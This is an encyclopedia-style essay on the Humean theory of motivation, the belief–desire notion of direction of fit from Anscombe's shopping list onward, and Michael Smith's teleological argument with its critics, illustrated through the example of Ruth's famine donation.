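# Direction of fit and the teleological argument for belief–desire psychology

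## The Humean theory of motivation and the idea of direction of fit

In the philosophy of mind and action, the Humean theory of motivation holds that a person acts for a reason only if they have a desire for some end and a belief that the action would bring that end about or be a way of achieving it. The theory is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), though scholars disagree over whether he held it. Its best-known modern defence, by the Australian philosopher Michael Smith, depends on a contrast called direction of fit. According to the slogan, a belief ought to match the world, whereas the world ought to match a desire. Smith argued from this contrast that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act.

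### Motivating reasons, and what the theory says about them

The Humean theory of motivation is only about motivating reasons, which explain why someone acts. Normative reasons are considerations that count in favour of an action. Suppose a woman runs out of her house to move her car because she thinks the street cleaners are coming today and she does not want a fine. In fact they come tomorrow. Her desire to avoid a fine and her belief about the cleaners together make up her motivating reason, though little counts in favour of moving the car. A person can also have a normative reason that does not motivate her. If gas is leaking in her cellar, she has an excellent normative reason to leave the house, but it will not motivate her to leave until she smells the gas.

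Some philosophers object to treating a motivating reason as a state of mind. If asked why she ran out, the woman will mention the street cleaners, not her own psychology. Sandis (2009), in *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’*, uses "non-psychologism" for the view that what motivates people belongs to the same category as normative reasons, namely facts or propositions. Most participants in the debate over the Humean theory set this view aside and use "motivating reason" for the psychological states that explain the action.

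Donald Davidson gave the standard modern formulation of such states in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that his "primary reason" consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain feature and a belief that the action in question has that feature. The woman favours actions that avoid fines and believes that moving the car is such an action.

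The Humean theory makes this pattern a requirement. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu says that action requires a desire, and that it requires no mental states other than a desire and a means–end belief. Humeans usually add that belief and desire are "distinct existences", meaning that no belief entails or contains a desire, so a person could have held any of her beliefs without having the desire. Without this addition, an opponent could agree that every action involves a desire but say that certain beliefs necessarily come with the desire, so that nobody could really believe a friend to be in trouble without wanting to help. Sinhababu also defends the claim that reasoning can change a desire only if there was a desire among its premises. Anti-Humeans hold that some beliefs can motivate without the help of an independent desire. Sandis distinguishes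 a moderate version of this view, on which motivating reasons need only include beliefs, from a "pure" version, on which they consist only of beliefs.

An obvious objection to the Humean theory is that people do things they have no desire to do, as when a teacher spends Sunday marking essays but would rather not. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* lists several philosophers who have raised this objection, and begins its reply by distinguishing two senses of "desire". In the narrow sense, a desire is an inclination, an appetite or a liking, and the teacher has none for marking. In the broad sense, a desire is any state that disposes a person to bring something about, and the teacher has one because they are in fact marking the essays. Philosophers also call desires in the broad sense "pro-attitudes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) illustrates the term's range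 with examples such as craving gin, preferring mangoes to peaches, and having world conquest as one's goal. Philosophers dispute whether all these are fundamentally one kind of state.

Humeans need the broad sense of "desire", since the teacher is a counterexample to their theory if the word is used in the narrow sense. But several philosophers hold that a judgement that something is good or obligatory can lead to action by itself. If such a judgement disposes the teacher to mark the essays, it seems to count as a desire in the broad sense. The anti-Humean can then accept that every action involves a desire without changing her view. So a Humean also has to say what separates a desire from a belief, other than that it leads to action.

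### What Hume wrote

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) Hume declares that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On his account, we use reason to discover what is true or false and, in practical matters, what causes what. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reason can only direct an impulse that is already there. His second argument is that a passion "contains not any representative quality". Being angry, he says, no more involves reference to another object than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. An idea is true when it agrees with what it represents. Because a passion represents nothing, it cannot be true or false, and it cannot contradict anything we discover by reason.

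Modern Humeans have mostly dropped the second argument in this form. A desire for rain tomorrow is surely about something, and one can say exactly which weather would satisfy it. But if desires have content, that content can disagree with the facts, just as a belief's can, so Hume's reason for denying that desires can be true or false no longer works. Modern Humeans instead use direction of fit to distinguish belief from desire. On this view, both represent, but they differ in what follows when the representation and the world disagree.

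Hume saw that people who act without any felt inclination pose a difficulty for his theory. Qu, in *Hume's (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*, describes a student who revises for a test when she would like to be at a party, and who feels as though reason has told her what to do and she has obeyed. Hume answers that she has a calm passion, which produces little emotion and which people know more by its effects than by how it feels. Barry Stroud, among others, thought that Hume had little evidence for this, and proposed that a desire just is the state of being ready to act when one sees a way to the end. Qu thinks this proposal is worse than the problem it is meant to solve. If "passion" means whatever sets the end, then every action involves a passion, but only by definition, and the rationalists Hume was attacking could reply that reason is then a passion. Qu makes the same objection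 to John Bricke's reading of Hume in terms of direction of fit. Qu does not challenge Smith's theory, which Smith does not offer as an interpretation of Hume.

It is not clear that Hume thought beliefs inert. He describes a belief as a lively idea, something felt, and says that belief gives an idea an influence on the passions like that of an impression, only weaker. Sandis concludes that Hume was making a narrower claim than people suppose, namely that beliefs that come from reason alone cannot produce action by themselves. On this reading, moral beliefs do not come from reason alone, and they can move us. If Sandis is right, Hume did not hold the Humean theory. The theory could still be true, but its defenders would need to check what Hume's arguments were for before using them.

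### Why moral philosophers care

Much of the interest in the theory comes from ethics, where it is one of three claims that each look true but seem inconsistent with one another. Smith set them out in his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium with Lewis and Johnston. First, to judge an act right is to have a belief about it. Second, a person who makes that judgement necessarily has some motivating reason to do the act, though perhaps not a strong one. Third, motivating reasons consist partly of desires. Together these seem to imply that a certain belief is necessarily connected with a certain desire, which the doctrine of distinct existences rules out. Emotivists like A. J. Ayer, along with R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn, reject the first claim and say that moral judgements do not express beliefs, or not in the ordinary way. Philippa Foot (in her earlier work) and Peter Railton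 reject the second. They hold that most people want to do what is right because of their upbringing, and that someone could see that an act was right and not care. John McDowell rejects the third. Smith wanted to keep all three. He weakened the second to say that a person who judges an act right either has a motivating reason to do it or is irrational, which allows for people who are in despair or exhausted. He also looked for an account of rightness on which believing an act right could be tied to desiring to do it.

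### From the shopping list to the mind

Nearly all discussions of direction of fit start with Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up containing exactly the same words. But suppose the list says butter and the basket has margarine. If the list is the shopper's, Anscombe writes, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance", and it would be absurd for him to correct it by crossing out "butter". If the list is the detective's, the record is wrong and he should change it. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, quotes the passage at length, and later retellings tend to omit two of its details. First, the shopper may have written the list himself or got it from his wife. It stands in the same relation to what he buys either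 way, so Anscombe is treating an intention and an order alike. Second, she is describing a case where the discrepancy between list and basket is the only thing that constitutes a mistake.

She did not use the phrase "direction of fit" there, though the difference is now called that, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* says. J. L. Austin had used the phrase in 1953, in a paper on how words get applied to things. He distinguished starting with an object and looking for a word that fits it from starting with a word and looking for an object that fits it. Both are ways of describing something, so Austin's contrast was not yet one between describing and commanding.

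John Searle developed the idea of direction of fit in the 1970s. Archer illustrates it in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit* with two sentences, "The office door is shut" and "Shut the office door!" Both are about the door being shut. If the door is open, someone who said the first sentence has said something false and should take it back. Someone who said the second has said nothing false, and the appropriate response is for somebody to shut the door. In Searle's terms, the words of an assertion have to fit the world, while the world has to come to fit the words of an order.

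In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle extended the idea to states of mind, describing direction of fit as "responsibility for fitting". When a belief is false, the belief is at fault, and I can correct the situation by changing my mind. When an intention fails or a desire goes unfulfilled, I cannot correct the situation that way, so the world is, "so to speak", at fault. Belief is therefore usually said to have mind-to-world direction of fit and desire world-to-mind, where the first term names what has to adjust. Frost warns that these labels mislead anyone who thinks of causes, because when I act on a desire the causal influence runs from mind to world, but "mind-to-world" is the label for belief.

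Searle's test depends on a notion of what counts as correcting a mismatch. Someone who fails to get a job, and after a while stops wanting it, no longer has an unfulfilled desire, so a change of mind has removed the mismatch. Searle would have to answer that she did not thereby *correct* anything, whereas a person who gives up a false belief does. That may well be so, but he offers no account of what counts as correcting, since he takes direction of fit to be primitive and beyond analysis.

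The passage that philosophers quote most often comes from Mark Platts's *Ways of Meaning* (1979). Platts writes that beliefs aim at the true, that falsity is a decisive failing in a belief, and that one should discard a false belief. Desires aim at realisation. If the world is not as I desire it to be, that is not yet a failing in the desire or a reason to get rid of it; instead, "the world, crudely, should be changed". This has become the canonical statement of the view, but Sobel and Copp point out that Platts does not endorse it. According to Frost, he suspected that all desires involve elements of belief, in which case no desire would have only one direction of fit. In the symposium by Smith and colleagues, Smith names Platts alongside McDowell as an opponent of the Humean theory.

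### A tendency, a rule or an aim

In a few sentences, Platts conflates several ideas about what it is for a state to "have to" fit. One is a rule that people *should* drop false beliefs. Another is that belief has an aim, which truth fulfils. Smith later appealed instead to what people with beliefs and desires tend to do when they find that things are not as their state represents them. An account like Smith's is called dispositional, while a normative account explains direction of fit in terms of what ought to change, or what there is reason to change.

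Whether direction of fit is a rule or a tendency affects how we classify some states. A father may go on believing in his son's innocence while the evidence against it piles up. If direction of fit is a rule, his state is clearly a belief, though one he ought to give up. If it is a tendency, his state looks less like a belief the more stubborn he is, unless there is a way to discount the stubbornness. Desires raise a problem for the rule view instead. In Frost's example, a person has a passing desire to kill someone out of curiosity, and it is hard to find any sense in which the world should change to suit it. Platts may have written "crudely" to acknowledge this. The tendency view avoids this problem, since a nasty desire pushes a person towards action in the same way as a nice one.

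In the ordinary sense, it is people who have aims. A detective, for example, aims to get his record right. The claim that his *belief* aims at truth could be about him, about the rule, or about some function that beliefs serve, and these readings lead to different theories. Frost also asks whether "aiming" means the same thing for beliefs and desires. A desire for rain is satisfied when rain falls. If that is all it takes for a desire to reach its aim, then a belief that it will rain "reaches" something in the same way when the rain comes, and "aiming" does not distinguish beliefs from desires.

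Miracchi and Carter, in *Refitting the Mirrors*, try to state what defenders of direction of fit have in common. They list three claims. Mental states come in two directions of fit. A state succeeds when it and the world match in that state's direction. Finally, it is part of the nature of a belief that it ought to fit the world, and part of the nature of a desire that the world ought to fit it. They count Smith among those who accept all three, but the third does not match his account, which contains no "ought". The various theorists probably share less than a theory, only the idea that there are two directions of fit and the conviction that the difference between them matters.

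### Was it Anscombe's idea?

Frost argues that Anscombe did not have that picture of belief and desire, as part of a larger case that the whole notion of direction of fit is hopeless. Anscombe contrasts mistakes of judgement with mistakes of performance. A performance is an event, not a mental state that could be belief's counterpart, and she does not mention desire in the passage. Frost thinks that bringing in desire matters, because failing to carry out an intention can be a mistake in what one does, whereas I make no mistake of any kind if I fail to act on an unwelcome desire to kill somebody. Anscombe allows exceptions even for intentions. She imagines a man in Oxford whose shopping list includes tackle for catching sharks. He comes home without it, but we would not say he had made a mistake in performance, since there was no shop where he could have bought it.

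Anscombe's purpose was also different. The passage leads into her claim that modern philosophy has overlooked practical knowledge, the knowledge people have, without observing themselves, of what they are intentionally doing. In one of her examples, a man says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. His mistake is in what he does, and he need not have any false belief about the buttons. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intention remarks that Anscombe appears to explain intention without treating it as a mental state, which would make her an unlikely source for a theory about two kinds of mental state.

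Archer describes the question as still under debate, but takes Anscombe to be the chief inspiration for the usual analysis. Frost's reading seems to fit her text better. If so, the generalisation is Searle and Platts's rather than hers, though they may still have been right to make it. The shopping list example shows that two lists with the same words can differ in what counts as a mistake. The Humean also needs to show that *every* state that moves a person resembles the shopper's list, and that no belief does.

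### Some awkward cases

The metaphor of direction of fit can be tested on states other than the ones it was made for, such as wishes that nobody can fulfil. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desire mentions the wish never to have been born and the desire that pi be a rational number. One could reply that these are wishes and not desires, but a wish is certainly not a belief either, and the metaphor has no third direction. Another reply, also in the entry, is that even here people have dispositions to act, though sensible people are unlikely to act on them. Such wishes are a problem for someone who wants direction of fit to divide up the whole mind, but not for a Humean about motivation, because they do not move anyone towards what is wished for.

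Frost gives a case in which the desire is about the present. Suppose I want the car to be red now, but I see that it is blue. I could paint it, but that would make it red later, which is not what I wanted. I should sensibly give up the desire, and I probably will when I see the car, much as I would give up a belief that it was red.

People can also want what they already have. A happily married man wants to be married to his wife and believes that he is. Both states match the facts, so an observer could not tell the desire from the belief by inspecting the match. Nothing *should be changed* to fit anything. Direction of fit therefore has to concern what would happen, or would be called for, if the match broke down. This amendment is harmless enough, and it is useful because a lot of action goes into keeping things as they are, as when a walker holds her umbrella up to stay dry.

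Assuming and fantasising complicate the account of belief's direction of fit. The philosopher David Velleman classed them with belief, on the ground that to assume or imagine something is to regard it as true rather than as something to bring about. Yet a mathematician who assumes that there is a largest prime number, in order to prove that there isn't, is not obliged to drop the assumption because it is false. If having mind-to-world direction of fit means being open to correction by the facts, assumptions do not have it. Archer takes this to show that direction of fit and openness to correction are distinct.

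Hope is perhaps the hardest of these to place. Suppose a candidate is waiting for her examination result and hopes that she passed. The marks are already in, so her hope cannot be a matter of changing the world, and if she reads that she failed, she will lose it as quickly as she would lose a belief. But if she has failed and has not heard yet, her hope is not mistaken in the way that a belief that she had passed would be. It seems plausible that her hope is a compound of a desire to have passed and a belief that she may have, each with its own direction of fit. But then what we ordinarily call a single attitude may have both directions of fit, and an anti-Humean will ask why the judgement that one ought to do something could not have both too.

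## Michael Smith's teleological argument, premise by premise

Smith thought that no belief could have both directions of fit, and he used that thought to defend the Humean theory of motivation. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, put forward what philosophers now call the teleological argument, from the Greek word for a goal or end. He developed it in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). It has three premises and a conclusion:

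(a) Having a motivating reason is, among other things, having a goal.

(b) Having a goal is being in a state with which the world must fit.

(c) Being in a state with which the world must fit is desiring.

So having a motivating reason is, among other things, desiring.

Suppose that Ruth reads about a famine and comes to believe that she ought to help the people who are starving. She believes that a certain charity will feed some of them if she sends it fifty pounds, and she sends the money. She feels no sympathy, and she would have enjoyed spending the money on dinner. If a friend asks why she sent it, she says that she ought to help.

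### The claim that Smith defends

Smith takes his formal statement of what a motivating reason consists of from Davidson. Let A be an agent, and let φ and ψ stand for things she might do. A state R is A's motivating reason to φ at a given time if and only if, for some ψ, R consists of A's desire to ψ and her belief that she would ψ if she were to φ. The desire and the belief must also be "appropriately related". In Ruth's case, φ is sending the money, and ψ could be feeding people in the famine.

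ψ could also be doing what she ought to do. Ruth would then have a desire to do what she ought, and her belief that she ought to send the money would tell her how to satisfy it. It would be a means–end belief, in the broad sense that includes beliefs about what counts as doing what. On the first reading her moral belief is no part of her motivating reason, though it may explain how she came to want people to be fed. The Humean theory is neutral between these readings, and the difference between them matters later.

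The formula is about which states could explain an action, so a person can have a motivating reason that she does not act on. Ruth may want to pay less tax and believe that charitable gifts reduce her bill, though this had nothing to do with her sending the money. Davidson used cases like this to argue that motivating reasons must be causes. Holton explains in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* (2009) that a desire and a belief that fit an action explain it only if they caused it in the right way. Smith's argument does not depend on this causal requirement. In *Ethics and the A Priori* (2004), he describes motivating reasons as states that explain behaviour teleologically "and perhaps causally".

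Smith distinguishes this principle from a weaker one, on which an agent has a motivating reason only if she has a suitable desire and belief. The weaker principle requires the desire but allows that something else might motivate her. Thomas Nagel could accept it, since in *The Possibility of Altruism* he agreed that a desire underlies every intentional action, but thought that some of these desires are there only because the agent has reasoned her way to them. Smith wants the stronger principle, on which the desire is part of what motivates her.

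The three premises concern only the desire, but the principle also includes a means–end belief. The belief is needed because Ruth's goal does not by itself explain why she went to her bank's website instead of, say, the cinema. Hardly anyone disputes that the belief is needed. The dispute is over whether her goal requires a desire.

### Having a reason and having a goal

The first premise is that whoever has a motivating reason has a goal. The argument for it is that explaining an action by the agent's reasons means saying what she was trying to achieve. We can also explain behaviour in other ways. In an example from Holton, someone stands on another person's foot. His motivating reason is his desire to hurt the person, together with his belief that standing on their foot hurts them. He may think this is the best way to hurt them only because he is drunk. His drunkenness is then a reason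 why he thinks so, but it is not another of his goals. The premise therefore does not cover every psychological fact that helps to explain what someone does.

Explanations that do not mention a goal may still assume one. Smith discusses explanations that cite the agent's ignorance. Suppose Ruth sends her money to a closed account because she does not know that the charity has changed banks. Her ignorance explains what she did only because she was trying to get money to the charity. Smith thinks much of the appeal of explaining actions by desires and means–end beliefs is that it unifies explanations that otherwise look very different.

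The premise would be false if "reason" meant a normative reason. The famine may have given Ruth an excellent reason to send money last week, before she had heard of it or had any goal concerning it. A person can also have a goal when nothing counts in favour of pursuing it, like Galahad in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, whose activity is a pointless means to indefensible ends. Smith accepts that a cat has a motivating reason to meow at the door in the morning, since she is hungry and wants food. He does not think she has normative reasons, because she is not sophisticated enough to act on a consideration that justifies what she does.

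A person's goal can explain his action even if he does not think it counts in favour of what he does. Smith's example is the perverse agent, described by Michael Stocker, who does something *because* he thinks there is reason not to do it. Smith's example counters the possible objection that people, unlike cats, act on what they take to be justifications, so that explanation and justification cannot be separated.

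Jonathan Dancy, a non-psychologist about motivating reasons, would reject the premise for another reason. He would say that Ruth acted because people were starving, which is a fact about them, not about her. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) repeats an answer that he and Philip Pettit gave in 1990. When Ruth deliberates, the starving people are in the foreground of her attention. Her desire and belief are in the background, and they explain why the fact that people are starving moves her. Smith is willing to call that fact a motivating reason too, but only as an addition to the psychological account. He says that animals that cannot deliberate have no considerations in the foreground, and we still need desires and beliefs to explain what they do. This seems a good reply to anyone who wants to do without psychological states altogether. It does not show that the background state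 must be a desire, because an anti-Humean can say that it is a belief.

Other critics, including Rosalind Hursthouse, have pointed to things people do intentionally but not *in order to* achieve anything, like jumping for joy. A Humean can reply that a goal need not be a result beyond the action itself. Someone who jumps for joy wants to jump and knows that she is jumping. This reply makes the premise easier to defend, but it uses a thin notion of a goal, which covers anything a person does intentionally and not just what she does it for.

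### Goals and the world

According to the second premise, a goal is a state with which the world must fit. Suppose Ruth reads that the charity's lorries are stuck at the border and nobody has eaten. She looks for another charity rather than concluding that her goal was mistaken. If she had *believed* that the food had arrived, the same news would have been a reason to stop believing it.

Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, calls the first kind of mismatch "ground for" changing the world and the second "ground for" changing the belief. This wording is normative, since a ground for doing something is presumably a reason to do it. His official account of direction of fit, however, is dispositional. The second premise is plausible on either reading, but a defender of the argument has to use the same one throughout.

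The premise is consistent with people giving up goals when they learn how things are. If Ruth found out that no food could get through, she might sensibly stop trying. But she would stop because the goal was out of reach, not merely because it had yet to be achieved.

Someone could reject the premise by saying that having a goal is just judging that something is worth bringing about. On that view, Ruth's goal is a belief about value, and it is true or false depending on whether feeding the hungry is worth doing. A critic like Frost, who thinks the idea of direction of fit is hopeless, would reject the premise because he would not grant that the premise has a clear sense. But most anti-Humeans can accept that Ruth has a goal and that the world has to change to fit it, and then ask what kind of state she is in.

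### Why desires cannot be feelings

Smith has to say what desires are before he can say that Ruth is in a state of desire. The natural idea is that they are feelings. Hume seems to have thought so, and he treated desires as impressions, which are things a person feels. On this view, you find out what you want by noticing how you feel, roughly as you find out that you are in pain.

If that were right, the teleological argument would fail, because the world must fit Ruth's goal but she has no feeling that we could identify with a desire. The Humean would have to appeal to something like Hume's calm passions and say that she has a feeling too faint to notice.

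Smith argues that desires need not feel like anything. Perhaps some must, and hunger is the best candidate. But a hungry person can be distracted, and Holton remarks that it is unclear whether the feeling then goes away or the person merely stops noticing it. Long-standing desires are a clearer case. For thirty years a father may want his children to do well, even while he is asleep or doing his accounts, without having a feeling that lasts all that time. People also make mistakes about what they want. A man may sincerely deny that he wants his former wife back, even though he keeps finding reasons to go to her street. If a desire were simply a feeling, it would be hard to see how he could overlook it.

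A further problem is that only states with content have a direction of fit. Ruth's goal is *that people in the famine be fed*, and we can say exactly what would have to happen for the world to fit it, but nothing would count as the world fitting a pang or an itch. If desires were feelings with content added, the content would determine what the world has to be like for the desire to be fulfilled, but the feeling would not explain why a mismatch calls for a change in the world and not in the desire. Dread can also have content, and people who dread an exam are not trying to bring it about.

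Smith therefore proposes that desires are dispositions. On this view, wanting people to be fed is being disposed to do whatever one believes would feed them. If Ruth believed writing to her MP would do more than sending money, she would be disposed to write, and if she believed neither would help, she would be disposed to do neither. Her desire is a single disposition that shows itself in different actions as her beliefs change. Holton notes that dispositions are closely related to conditional claims about what a person would do, though probably not identical with them. Hunger can still have its characteristic feeling on this account, but the feeling is not what makes it a desire.

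This view of desire lets Smith attribute a desire to Ruth based on what she did and would do, regardless of what she felt. It also gives meaning to the phrase "the world must fit", because a person with such a disposition tends to change the world when she finds that it does not match her desire.

Holton thinks the account may go too far in excluding feelings from desire. He mentions Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. The man is certainly disposed to turn on radios, but many people hesitate to say that he *wants* to. Perhaps a desire must involve some pleasure in the prospect of getting what one wants. Smith need not worry much about this as an objection to the claim that desires motivate, because he could say that the man desires in the broad sense but not the narrow one, or that he acts from compulsion and not intentionally.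 But if the man does act intentionally without desiring what he is doing, then something less than a desire can produce an action, and the argument's conclusion is false.

### Where the two explanations of Ruth part

An anti-Humean can now agree with Smith that Ruth had a goal, that the world had to change to fit it, and that desires are dispositions. Here is how each would explain what Ruth did.

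The Humean says Ruth wanted people in the famine to be fed, or wanted to do what she ought, and believed sending the money was a way to do it. Her belief that she ought to help would not have moved her without a desire. Someone else could have had the same beliefs, including the moral one, and kept the money.

The anti-Humean says that Ruth believed she ought to help and believed that sending money would help, and that these two beliefs together moved her. If the Humean insists that she must also have *wanted* to help, the anti-Humean can agree, if that only means she was disposed to help. On the anti-Humean's view, she had this disposition because she believed she ought to help, and there was no separate state alongside the belief.

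They diverge at premise (c), the step from "Ruth is in a state with which the world must fit" to "Ruth is in a state of desire, and not of belief". If we call any state with world-to-mind direction of fit a desire, the first half of that conclusion follows by definition. But the definition doesn't rule out that Ruth's moral belief is also such a state. To rule this out, Smith needs the further claim that no belief has world-to-mind direction of fit. In *Reason and Desire* he asserts directly that beliefs are "in their nature unsuited to embodying the having of goals".

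He supports the claim with his dispositional definition of the two directions of fit. A belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that its content is false, whereas a desire tends to last and to dispose her to make its content true. One state cannot do both with the same content. The anti-Humean will point out that Ruth's belief, *that she ought to help*, has a different content from her goal, *that people be fed*. Smith's premise therefore depends on whether a single state, called a besire, could be both a belief with the first content and a desire with the second.

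Some people who are not defending moral beliefs also resist premise (c). Hopes and wishes seem to have world-to-mind direction of fit, and they are not obviously desires. Holton reports that Smith responds by replacing "desire" with Davidson's term "pro-attitude" and restating the theory. Holton warns that the theory would be trivial if whatever gets a person to act counted as a pro-attitude. He doubts that Smith means this, because Smith does not dismiss besires by simply calling them desires. But if desires have features of their own, it is an open question whether every action comes from a state with those features. Holton suggests intentions as a possible exception, because they can move people to act and people seem to have a control over them that they lack over their desires. If Ruth decided in January to give fifty pounds in June, her intention may be what gets her to the bank's website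 when June comes. A Humean would have to show that intentions consist of desires and beliefs, or settle for the conclusion that motivation requires *some* state that is not a belief.

### What follows about reason and desire

Smith denies that Ruth's morality rests on a brute liking, even if the argument works. He thinks reason can both produce and criticise the desire behind it.

In *Reason and Desire* Smith compares forming a desire on the basis of beliefs with forming a belief on the basis of other beliefs. Ruth believes that if the charity is honest, her money will reach the hungry. She also believes that the charity is honest, so she concludes that her money will reach them. The first two beliefs explain the third, but they are not her *motives* for holding it, because she did not come to believe it in order to achieve something. A gambler who believes in his luck because he wants it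 to be true does have a motivated belief. Smith says that beliefs might likewise rationally produce a desire without motivating it, in which case the explanation of the desire would be rational but not teleological.

So Ruth may have begun with only beliefs and reasoned her way to wanting people to be fed. If she did, the new desire and her means–end belief would still constitute her motivating reason, as the theory requires. Smith therefore thinks Nagel was wrong to describe desires that come from beliefs as "motivated" by them, though philosophers still use the term. Smith's theory is weaker on this point than Sinhababu's, on which reasoning can produce a desire only if it starts from one.

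Smith does not claim that desires actually arise from belief alone. He describes two ways of being a rationalist about morality. On the first, producing certain desires is part of the proper functioning of certain beliefs, so Ruth's belief that people need help would lead her, if she were rational, to want to help them. On the second, every fully rational person already desires to promote what other people want, and Ruth's beliefs only show her how. Smith thinks our ordinary explanations are too unsystematic to decide between the two. When we say that a man lifted his heel because he saw that it was on someone's gouty toe, we mention no desire. That may be because none was needed, or because we took it for granted that he did not want to cause pain.

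Pettit, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), complained that Smith's argument does not touch the central issue between Humeans and their opponents. Smith agrees that whether beliefs cause and justify the desires that move us is a crucial question, but says it is different from his. The two questions do seem to be different, but separating them limits what his argument shows against anti-Humeans. Many of them mainly want to show that Ruth could come to act well by thinking about what she ought to do, without happening to have the right desire beforehand, and this is possible even if every premise of Smith's argument is true. The premises do rule out the view that her moral belief itself was her motive.

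The conclusion still leaves desires open to rational criticism. Hume thought, roughly, that a desire can be called unreasonable only because it comes from a false belief, as when a man wants to drink from a glass that he thinks contains gin and tonic but that contains gin and petrol. Smith argues that this leaves out a kind of mistake. Someone might want to buy a Picasso and believe that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, but have no desire to buy that painting. All his beliefs may be true and all his inferences sound, so the fault is in what he wants. Smith adds that the principle this person has broken needs careful wording. Smith says that he himself wants money and believes he could get it by killing his wife and collecting the insurance, but he is surely not irrational for having no desire to do so.

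Finally, the argument is about motivating reasons, so it does not imply that all reasons depend on desires. In the next chapter of *The Moral Problem*, "An Anti-Humean Theory of Normative Reasons", Smith connects what people have normative reason to do with what they would want if their desires were immune to rational criticism, and he requires that everyone in that condition would want the same things. If he is right, Ruth could have a normative reason to send money even if doing so would serve none of her current desires.

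This theory also explains how Ruth's moral belief could lead to a desire. Suppose she believes that she would want herself to give if her desires were fully coherent, but she has no desire to give. Her state of mind would be more coherent if she had that desire. Smith holds that a rational person has a capacity to move towards coherence, and that exercising it can bring her desires into line. He argues that she doesn't first need a desire to be coherent, which would itself need explaining, because bringing her desires into line in this way is not an action and so needs no motivating reason. Ruth has certain thoughts or imagines certain things because it is rational for her to do so, and her desires change as a result. In 2004 Smith called an earlier version of his own explanation "completely wrong".

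### Smith's later view

Smith has continued to hold the Humean theory of motivation. In *The motivation argument for non-cognitivism*, Smith (2009) restates it as the view that actions come from what agents want the world to be like and what they believe they can do to make it so. In *Humeanism about Motivation*, Smith (2010) identifies the "deeper objection" to the theory as the claim that Hume was wrong to think that desire and belief are distinct existences. The explanations of Ruth also differ on this point.

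In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, thirty years after the book, Smith still includes Hume's view of motivation among the claims that generate the problem. He also applies it to magpies, great white sharks and perhaps even some insects, whose behaviour he thinks is complex enough to need explaining by desires and means–end beliefs. He suggests that the most primitive case is presumably an innate drive connected to an animal's perception and motor system.

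Smith has given up his earlier defence of morality. In the book he argued that all ideally rational beings would end up with the same basic desires, and he now says that he failed to show this. He imagines two excellent philosophers, one a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, who each consider the other's premises and find grounds for rejecting them. To say which of them reasons ideally, we would already have to know what is desirable, but the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to settle that. He now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. He starts from the standard picture of agents as beings that have desires and act on beliefs about how to satisfy them, and he thinks his new argument shows that every agent capable of reflection has moral obligations, whatever she wants.

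## Direction of fit as a difference in dispositions

To conclude that a desire, not her moral belief, moved Ruth, Smith needs a way to tell the two kinds of state apart. In *The Moral Problem*, he proposes distinguishing them by how each responds when the world turns out not to match its content.

Let p be any proposition, such as that the kitchen window is shut. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not p. A desire that p tends to endure despite such a perception, and it disposes her to bring it about that p. So if two people look up and see that the window is open, the one who believed it was shut will normally stop believing this, while the one who wanted it shut will normally still want that and may get up to close it.

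Smith says that this is a rough description of one difference among others in the functional roles of belief and desire, meaning what typically causes them and what they typically cause. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, explains that Smith keeps "ought" out of the definition because he wants to use beliefs and desires to analyse normative judgement, and the analysis would be circular if he had already explained them in normative terms.

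### Why a perception "with the content that not p"

The slogan is that beliefs should match the facts, but a fact has no effect on a belief until the believer takes it in. If the window blows open while a woman is asleep, she will go on believing that it is shut. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, point out that Smith's account therefore needs a second state of mind, which represents the fact and then acts on the existing belief or desire. They call the second state the "introduced state" and the existing one the "background state". They add that one might worry that this already departs from the original idea, which was about how states of mind depend on the world.

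Smith cannot use the belief that not p as the introduced state, even though people generally stop believing something when they come to believe the opposite, because he is trying to explain what beliefs are. He also cannot use "perceives that the window is open", because we would say this of someone only if she believed the window was open. But she can have a perception *with the content that* the window is open without believing it, for instance if she thinks her eyes are deceiving her. Smith's awkward phrase specifies what the perception represents without implying that she accepts it.

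Sobel and Copp also consider the kind of seeing whose object is a thing or an event. Oedipus can see his mother come into the room without believing that his mother has come in, because he does not know who she is. Since this kind of seeing does not presuppose the belief, Smith's account would not be circular if it relied on it. But for the same reason, the account would fail. Oedipus may have believed that his mother was elsewhere, and seeing her gives him no tendency to stop believing it.

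### The driver and the puddles

On a hot day, a driver sees what looks like water on the road ahead, so she has a perception with the content that the road is wet. She has driven in summer before, though, and still believes that the road is dry. According to Smith's definition, her belief should at least tend to disappear. Sobel and Copp say that an experienced driver has no such tendency, and that the perception could drive out her belief only if she thought the perception was accurate.

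This puts Smith in a dilemma. If the introduced state involves the driver's accepting that the road is wet, it is or includes a belief, and the definition is circular. If it is only an appearance, the definition is false, because people routinely dismiss appearances. Gregory's *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) describes this objection as a standard one. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) accepts that Smith's introduced state looks and functions like a belief, and recommends that Humeans adopt a normative account instead. Sobel and Copp, however, think that the same dilemma arises for normative accounts.

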